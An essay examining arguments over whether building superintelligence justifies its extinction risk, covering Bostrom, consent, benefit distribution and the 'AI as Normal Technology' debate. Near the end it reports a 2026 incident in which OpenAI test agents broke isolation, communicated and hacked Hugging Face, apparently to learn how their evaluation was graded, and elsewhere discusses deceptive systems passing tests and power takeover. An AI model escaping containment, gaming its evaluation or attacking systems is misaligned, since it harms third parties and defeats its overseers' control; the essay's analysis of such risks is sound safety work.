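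Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the book's website, they suggest another alternative for anyone who wants immortality, which is to have their brain preserved after death until medicine can revive them. They think this offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence, and it endangers nobody else. But nobody has revived a preserved human brain, and few people could obtain the procedure today. The suggestion is a reasonable answer to a rich person who would risk everyone's life to extend their own, but it does little for most of the 170,000 people who die each day.

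### Whether people would accept the trade

Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, since they already risk death every day for lesser pleasures. He would accept a "substantial" risk of extinction if the only alternative were to stop AI entirely, but he gives no figure and cites no survey.

In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, Häggström expects the opposite. He imagines asking ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks most would swear rather than name a percentage.

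The limited polling gives Decker little support. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked American adults whether they would have medical treatment that slowed ageing and let them live to 120 or beyond. Only 38% said they would, and 56% said they would not, although Pew mentioned no risk. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proved safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

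Neither survey offered people a long life in exchange for a stated chance of extinction. Some of Pew's respondents may have pictured decades of frailty, and might have answered differently if promised youth as well. Bostrom notes that people can misjudge their own interests. But if the public says no and developers go ahead on the grounds that it has misjudged its interests, they are no longer relying on Decker's claim that people would agree. Häggström calls this paternalism, and particularly objects to it when the treatment might kill everyone.

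### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his calculation. Häggström finds this strange because Bostrom became known for arguing that the enormous number of possible future people makes preventing extinction so important. Bostrom has replied to critics that he does not think only the interests of existing people matter, and that he wanted to see what follows from one part of a more complicated moral view.

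Decker thinks it is more responsible to go by the preferences of people now alive than to include future people. He admits that those who would be born in a world without AGI would refuse the gamble, since they gain nothing from it and might never live if it is taken. But he argues that which people are born depends on the exact moment of each conception, so almost any change to the world would lead to different people being born. Consulting future people fairly would therefore mean consulting everybody who could ever have existed.

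A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning. Suppose that people in 1800, who had 30 years left on average, had believed that some machine would either kill everyone or let them live for 1,400 years. By Bostrom's simplest calculation, they should have used it even if the chance of extinction was 97%. If it had killed them, nobody alive today would have been born. Decker might reply that we would not have existed to mind, but he says much the same about dying, which he thinks does not matter to the dead. If that makes extinction less bad, it also makes death from old age less bad, which weakens the reason for wanting AGI to prevent it.

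Existing people care about the future too. Many parents would reject a launch that improved their own prospects if it endangered their children. Bostrom replies that people also love their parents and grandparents, who would gain from an early launch, so these concerns may roughly cancel out. His reply covers only relatives who are already alive, and leaves out people's hopes of having grandchildren or of seeing their language or country survive.

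Opinion about whether extinction is uniquely bad is less settled than either side suggests. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's comparison between a disaster that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone. Most participants did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad when asked plainly, but many more did when told that humanity would have a very good future if it survived.

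The weight people give to the future affects their behaviour as well as their survey answers. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Better safety techniques might then fail to reduce the danger, because a selfish developer could respond by launching a system that would otherwise have seemed too risky.

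### The patient's choice

In 1914 a New York court considered the case of Mary Schloendorff, who had agreed to an examination under ether but, by her account, had refused an operation. The surgeon removed a tumour while she was unconscious. The court said that a surgeon who operates without a patient's consent commits an assault, however good the medical reasons. A surgeon can therefore wrong a patient by performing an operation that is in her interest.

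Bostrom compares superintelligence to surgery, but his paper does not discuss consent, which Häggström considers elitist. Häggström thinks developers should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by saying that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that someone may still analyse the options to help them choose.

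That is a fair defence of his paper, but it does not help a company that wants to use the paper to justify going ahead, because it leaves the decision with the patients. With AGI, the patients are all 8.2 billion people, including healthy children. The company, as the surgeon, can only operate on all of them at once and expects to make a fortune if the operation succeeds.

### The Faust parameter

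Aaronson proposed the "Faust parameter", named after the scholar who sells his soul to the devil, for the highest risk of extinction at which someone would still want AI development to continue. Häggström reports that Aaronson put his own at 2%, partly because humanity faces many other threats and AI might save us from them.

A 2% risk of immediate death takes about 0.8 years of life, on average, from someone with 40 years left. AGI would make up for that if it lengthened the average life by ten months, so Aaronson's figure can be reasonable even without 1,400-year lifespans. But Häggström judges the actual risk to be well into double digits, so even if everyone agreed to a 2% risk, that would not justify what the companies are doing.

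The 2% figure also has to cover all of AI development. If each new model carried a 2% risk, humanity would have worse than even odds of surviving 35 of them. To keep the total risk within 2%, each of the 35 could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. Companies that release models separately would have to agree on how to divide this allowance, and so far nobody requires them to.

The benefits of successive AI models do not accumulate as the risks do. If the tenth model cures ageing, the company that releases the eleventh cannot use that cure to justify a further risk. It has to show what its own model adds, which may be only a small improvement in programming help. Bostrom's mathematical models avoid this problem by assuming a single launch, though he acknowledges that superintelligence might arrive in a series of smaller steps.

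People's Faust parameters also differ. Someone who would accept 0.1% has to live with the same risk as someone who would accept 2%.

### Who would get the extra years

Bostrom assumes that a successful launch gives everyone the long life. He mentions that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, and that the people who carry out the launch might receive much of the profit and glory, but he leaves these questions aside.

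His simplest model shows how much they matter. In it, each person has only a certain chance of receiving the treatment if AGI succeeds, and otherwise lives the 40 years they would have had anyway. The highest risk of extinction each person should accept is then as follows:

| Chance of receiving the treatment | Highest acceptable risk, no discounting | Highest acceptable risk, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
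| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even a small chance of 1,400 years of life is worth a great deal if future years are not discounted. If they are, someone with a 10% chance of treatment should reject the 10% risk that Hubinger gives for the next decade. People who can already tell that they will not get the treatment should accept no risk.

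New medicines have often reached poor people late. Effective combination treatment for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996, for more than $10,000 a year. Millions of Africans died before the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version in 2001 for about $350 a year, and most patients in Africa waited several years more. The treatment did eventually reach them, and a treatment for ageing might eventually reach poor people too. AGI might also make medicines very cheap to develop and produce, but lower prices wouldn't help people who die before they can get treatment.

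Driving and nuclear power spread their benefits more reliably, since people can gain from them without owning a lorry or shares in a power station. AI already benefits its users in a similar way, since anyone with a phone can get help with a tax form or a school essay for little or nothing.

However, unlike a power station, AGI would compete with most people for their jobs, because by definition it could do nearly all cognitive work. Suppose an accountant earns $60,000 a year and an AI system can do the same work for $5,000. An employer then has no reason to pay the accountant more than $5,000. Depending on the level of competition, the $55,000 saved goes to the employer's owners, the AI company or the customers. Even if it goes to the customers, the accountant may lose far more in wages than she saves through lower prices.

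People who own shares might gain enough from higher profits to make up for this, but the *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorest half of humanity owned about 2% of the world's wealth. Governments could tax the gains and distribute them, which would help people who live where the AI companies pay tax. But an Indian call-centre worker who loses her job to an American system has no vote in the United States and little claim on its tax revenue. Companies may promise to share the benefits, but people can rely on receiving only what somebody can make the companies pay.

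Keating's principle that those who gain from a dangerous activity should also bear its burdens further weakens the companies' case. The call-centre worker faces the same risk of extinction as an AI company's largest shareholder, but if the launch succeeds, the shareholder becomes richer and she loses her income. Considering only her wages, she would be better off without AGI, so no risk of extinction, however small, would be worth taking. She might still benefit overall if she received the medical treatment.

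### When the system obeys

People who lose their wages also lose bargaining power, because employers have to listen to workers who can strike, and governments need people who will pay taxes and fight. An army of AI systems that always obeyed its owner would not refuse orders, as human soldiers can. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow and failed within three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building.

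Some critics argue that building AGI could be a hostile act even if it worked as its developers intended. Whoever controlled the first superintelligence might be able to defeat any army, outcompete any company and stop anyone else from building a rival system. Other governments would have to trust the owner's good intentions indefinitely. A government that expected to end up at a rival's mercy might bomb the rival's data centres first, so people could die in a war over AGI before anyone had launched it.

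One reply is that industrialisation also gave some countries huge advantages, and few people would call building a steam engine an act of aggression. If AI improves gradually and several companies sell it, countries that fall behind have time to catch up, and customers can buy systems that serve their own interests and are unlikely to choose an AGI that serves only its maker.

This argument is persuasive if the leading developers stay close together, but it fails if one gets far enough ahead to stop the others. Rapid self-improvement by AI systems would make that more likely. The comparison with industrialisation is also less reassuring for countries that industrialised late, since several European powers used their advantage to conquer much of Africa and Asia. Those empires still depended on local soldiers and labourers, who could desert, strike or rebel, whereas the owner of an obedient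 superintelligence would not need them.

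## AI as a normal technology: whether the missing features return

Electricity and the internet changed nearly everything, but the changes took decades and people kept control of both technologies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the same of AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

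If they are right, AI belongs with cars and chemical works. It would cause many separate accidents, and people could learn from each one.

### Harm from use

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, rather than when companies develop it. A model that could run an electricity grid does not endanger anyone's supply until somebody connects it to a grid. Before that happens, engineers have to build a product around the model, a grid operator has to choose it and a regulator may have to approve it, and any of them can refuse.

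They also think people are slow to adopt AI where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because complicated models fail in ways that testers miss. For example, the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests. But it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. In practice, the tool missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

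Hospitals were already using the tool when these failures became known, so patients suffered from its mistakes. But a hospital can switch off a bad tool and other hospitals can learn from its experience, much as engineers and legislators learned from accidents with cars and reactors.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. In one thought experiment, someone tells a powerful AI system to make paperclips, and it takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. They reply that nobody would give such a system the chance. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with anything important.

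Early tests are a good safeguard against a system that misbehaves openly, but a system that behaved well until it had enough power to do otherwise would pass them. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, because developers can look for it by inspecting a model's internals and using other AI systems. They would also rely on ordinary security measures, such as giving each system access only to what its task requires and stopping it automatically when it crosses a set limit.

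### Races to cut safety

Companies racing each other may skip these precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this happened in many industries, including mining, steamboats, meatpacking and early aviation, until regulation ended it.

They think these races happened because companies didn't have to pay for the harm their accidents did to other people. Suppose a stronger boiler costs a steamboat owner an extra $2,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of an explosion from 2% to 0.5%. An explosion would destroy a $50,000 boat and do $500,000 of harm to the passengers. The stronger boiler saves the owner only $750 a year on average, so a competitor without it can charge lower fares. But it prevents an average of $8,250 of harm a year, counting both the boat and the passengers. If the law makes owners pay for injured passengers, or requires the stronger boiler, no owner gains by leaving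 it out.

Boiler explosions in the United States had killed more than 2,000 people by the time Congress set up an effective system of inspection in 1852. An 1838 law had done little good. Regulation of AI may also come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a company might be so powerful that it could "take down civilization" before it went out of business. They consider such concentration of power a bigger problem than AI accidents.

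"AI as Normal Technology" uses driverless cars as its main example of safety paying off commercially. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, introduced its cars cautiously and became the leader in safety. General Motors' Cruise expanded more aggressively. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path, and California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors later closed the taxi business. One of Uber's test cars killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, and Uber eventually sold its driverless unit. Tesla, the fourth company the paper considers, faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny.

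Four companies are too few to prove that safety helps a company succeed, and Waymo also had a very rich parent company. But the accidents hurt Cruise and Uber for clear reasons. Everyone knew which car had hit which person, and California could take away a company's permit. American law requires no comparable permit to train an AI model or test it internally.

Governments might race one another too. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. Reactor accidents had local effects, and the public reaction held nuclear power back in many countries. They expect a country that deploys AI carelessly to suffer most of the accidents itself.

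Even reactor accidents are only roughly local, since fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders. Extinction would kill people in every country, so the comparison with power plants fails completely there. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if an American company risked extinction, a government that cared only about Americans would ignore about 96% of the expected deaths.

Narayanan and Kapoor use social media as their example of a technology that went worse than transport. Companies use AI to choose what people see, and competition from TikTok pushed them to rely on it more. When a car hits someone, the cause is usually clear and the maker's reputation suffers at once. It is much harder to show that a social media feed caused a teenager's depression, and researchers still disagree about the evidence. Regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of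 AI to turn out like transport and others like social media.

Regulation worked best where people could trace an accident to its source and the company or country responsible bore the consequences. Human extinction would hurt those responsible too, but nobody would be left to change the rules.

### Risks that may be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative risk*, meaning that its true level may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a course that would either hit or miss, so the 2% reflected only the astronomers' uncertainty, which further observations resolved. By contrast, if an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, most of the uncertainty is about how the future will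 unfold, and observations are unlikely to remove it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI will tend to seek power, and that the chance of extinction is 50% if it does and zero if it does not. The overall risk is then 5%, although the risk is not 5% in either case.

A speculative risk is a reason to do research before deciding. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere were right to do the calculation before the test, even though the risk turned out to be zero. Astronomers could safely wait for better data on the asteroid YR4, because watching an asteroid does not make it more likely to hit. But AI companies learn about advanced AI largely by building it, so the research may create the danger. If the risk is speculative, that is therefore at least as good a reason to wait as to go ahead.

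Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and a poker player can work out the odds of a hand from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a precise model, so they must rely on personal judgement. Their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. For example, Hubinger's estimate implies a yearly risk more than 200 times as high as the superforecasters' estimate.

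This is a good objection to treating 10% as a measurement, but it also applies to low estimates. If nobody can estimate the risk from AGI, no developer can supply the kind of evidence that nuclear regulators expect from reactor operators.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put more of the burden of justification on the regulator. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Some reasonable people reject the belief that AGI would probably kill everyone, but some also reject the belief that it would be safe, and a company that builds AGI because it believes AGI is safe puts them in danger. Anyone who, like Hansson, starts from a right not to be exposed to risk will think that the company, as well as the regulator, owes a justification to the people it endangers.

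### The four features if AI is normal

If AI spreads through hospitals, banks and factories over several decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, many organisations would create the risk, not just a handful of companies. A bank's AI agents might disrupt an airline's bookings, and the airline's agents might disrupt the bank's payments, so the two would endanger each other roughly as motorists do. Narayanan and Kapoor want to encourage this spread by making powerful AI widely available. But most individuals would be more like pedestrians than drivers, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe does not endanger anybody.

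Each person's risk of death would probably be small, because most accidents would affect only the people who depended on one system. Some harms could still be very large. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes widespread loss of data. They also fear that people will use AI for mass surveillance or to undermine democracy, though they think such harms are unlikely to be existential.

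People still couldn't easily avoid a technology that everyone else used. A patient cannot choose which sepsis tool the hospital runs, and a job applicant may never learn that software rejected the application. But if adoption takes decades, legislators have time to ban a harmful use, and regulators can force a company to withdraw a product, as California did with Cruise's cars. Being able to stop a use collectively partly makes up for being unable to avoid it individually, as long as someone can still switch the system off.

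Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect everyone to benefit automatically. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, until they redesigned their factories around it. AI may also increase inequality, as earlier technologies did. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to strengthen safety nets, compensate people who lose out from automation, and consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. So whether the people at risk also benefit depends on what governments do, including foreign ones they cannot vote for.

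Slow progress also weakens Bostrom's case for accepting a large risk, because that case depends on superintelligence soon curing ageing. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the need for experiments on people, such as drug trials, will limit how fast AI can advance knowledge. A defender of AI development can argue that AI is a normal technology whose dangers and benefits will both arrive gradually, or that it will transform human life within a few years, so the gain might justify a large risk. It is inconsistent to combine the small risk of the first view with the enormous benefit of the second.

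### Objections from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is a non-profit whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence within a few years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor.

A reply to "AI as Normal Technology" objects that the paper looked at hospitals and courts, which are unusually careful, whereas the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption. After an update in July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by the AI company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours, yet millions of people kept using it. The reply also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

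Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025 that such figures show little about what people use AI for. Most doctors surveyed by the American Medical Association used AI, but that included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reported that Kapoor and Narayanan later co-wrote a paper suggesting that developers measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability had lagged behind.

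The average doctor's caution matters much more for the economy than for the chance of a catastrophe, which may depend on the least careful user. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with governments, armed forces and AI companies. An AI company doesn't need a hospital committee's approval to use its newest model in its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious gap, because armed forces buy AI from the same companies as everyone else, and military competition may stop governments from regulating those companies.

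The deepest disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that the automation of research will increase gradually, with no sudden leap. The AI Futures Project also expects continuous progress, but points out that continuous progress can still be very steep. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in AI as Normal Technology that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the need for regulation or for organisations to change how they work. They admit that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

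Something like this may have begun. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites METR's assessment that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that most of the acceleration is probably due to AI itself. Williams is broadly sympathetic to sceptics such as Narayanan, but thinks that none of their arguments is decisive and that society should allow for the chance that they are wrong. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, this acceleration makes their view less likely to be right, though a doubling of speed is far short of superintelligence and new drugs would still have to go through trials.

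The AI Futures Project also rejects the idea of speculative risk. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would put the chance of nuclear war at 0% or 100%, just as with the asteroid. Skilled forecasters' estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war have differed by a factor of ten, yet Narayanan and Kapoor don't call that risk speculative. They also worry that AI will erode social trust, and nobody has a precise model of that either. They could reply that earlier technologies have damaged trust, while no machine has ever taken over the world. That is a reason to think a takeover is less likely than a loss of trust, but not to treat it as impossible.

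In early March 2020, some people saw how fast Covid-19 had spread in Wuhan and expected a global pandemic, while others thought that forecast relied on too many unproven assumptions. The AI Futures Project concludes that people who are very uncertain about a danger should not act as if they were certain of being safe. Some warnings are false alarms, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which the project also mentions, so one correct warning does not show which others to believe. But governments did not need to be certain of a pandemic before stocking up on masks.

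Finally, it doubts that ordinary security would hold against a very capable system. A good password keeps out most criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service, so spy agencies also check whether their own staff are loyal. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think controlling AI without first aligning it is possible and does not seem particularly hard.

### Where the two sides agree

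In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with three people who wrote *AI 2027*, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that could learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans and do nearly everything faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it within the next decade.

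Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect this to happen. They think strong AGI would have to develop through long experience outside the laboratory. If it arrived within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

The normal technology view is therefore a poor defence of building AGI soon. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that companies will fail to build it soon, but they do not predict that it would be safe if companies succeeded. A company that promises investors AGI within a few years cannot also cite them to show that its risks are ordinary.

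Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current systems autonomous control of things like nuclear weapons and data centres. They also wanted independent audits and warned that rapid, secret AI progress could be catastrophic.

### The Hugging Face break-in

An accident in July 2026 tested several of these claims. OpenAI was evaluating how well its agents could hack. METR (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the agents were trying to find out how the evaluation graded them.

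OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had reported a break-in to law enforcement. It emerged only on 21 July that no human had been involved, according to The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* (2026). Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) explains that the agents had reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some of Hugging Face's code repositories, but that the company found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped.

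The attack is a clear exception to the rule that harm comes from deployment. OpenAI had released only one of the two models involved, and the attack happened during its own testing, which no customer had asked for. If OpenAI's failure to keep the agents off the internet counts as deploying them, then a company can deploy a system without meaning to, and the customers and regulators who are supposed to be able to refuse it never get the chance.

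Unreliable agents can also be dangerous. A hospital would not use an agent that succeeded only 1% of the time, but if 700 such agents each tried once, independently, to break into a computer, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one succeeded. So the unreliability that slows adoption may do little to prevent this sort of harm.

Commentators at the University of Sydney see the break-in as a gross failure of security at OpenAI. They think talk of agents "going rogue" shifts the blame from the company to the technology. Their reading fits the normal technology view, since stricter limits on access and better monitoring might have prevented the attack. But OpenAI knew it was testing agents that could hack, and had good reason to contain them. Having ordinary precautions available is not enough if a leading AI company fails to take them even under those conditions.

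People who hold the normal technology view can also point to what happened next. The damage was limited, and Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents. OpenAI published a 37-page report and called the incident a warning, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that members of Congress demanded urgent action. Legislators responded to dangerous cars and factories in much the same way.

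The investigation had limits that an airline could not impose after a crash. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI and covered events only up to 13 July. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's own account of how it discovered and responded to the attack.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used "normal accident" after Three Mile Island to mean one that a complicated system with closely connected parts will sooner or later produce. People should expect more accidents that are "normal" in this sense, so the word is not reassuring. Kapoor and Narayanan mention another incident, in which OpenAI agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload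 malicious software.

Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's test was normal but that models are now capable enough for a failed test to do real damage. One of the independent investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Hugging Face could study this attack because the agents left many traces. A more capable system might leave fewer, or do damage that nobody could repair.

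### If the view is wrong

If governments rely on the normal technology view and it is wrong, everyone on Earth suffers the consequences, including people who never believed it. AI companies would suffer too, but they would have made money in the meantime. If governments restrict AI and the view is right, sick people may wait longer for treatments, and small companies may lose the chance to compete.

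Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions would also create dangers. If only a few companies or governments could build powerful AI, they would gain great power over everyone else. Many products would depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer researchers could study the models closely enough to make them safer. As AI became cheaper to build, governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, which means preparing society to withstand shocks, for example by strengthening computer security and giving defenders access to powerful AI.

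This is a serious objection, because a government that concentrates power does impose a risk on its citizens. Its weight depends on the size of the risks on each side. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the normal technology view is wrong, and that if it is wrong, unrestricted development has a 20% chance of causing extinction. The total risk is then 2%, or 164 million expected deaths. If restrictions would halve that risk, they are worthwhile unless they add at least one percentage point to the chance of something equally bad. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject these numbers as ungrounded, but nobody has better grounds for estimating the chance of a permanent tyranny.

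Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against rules that restrict everyone except a few favoured companies. The AI Futures Project says it does not want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This would avoid some of the concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. But it is harder to check that everyone keeps to the delay when more companies and countries have advanced AI, so whoever enforced it would need considerable power.

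Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some of their proposals, such as encouraging companies to release models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these proposals cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Changing course is easier with a restriction, which governments can repeal if it proves unnecessary, although whoever profits from it may resist.
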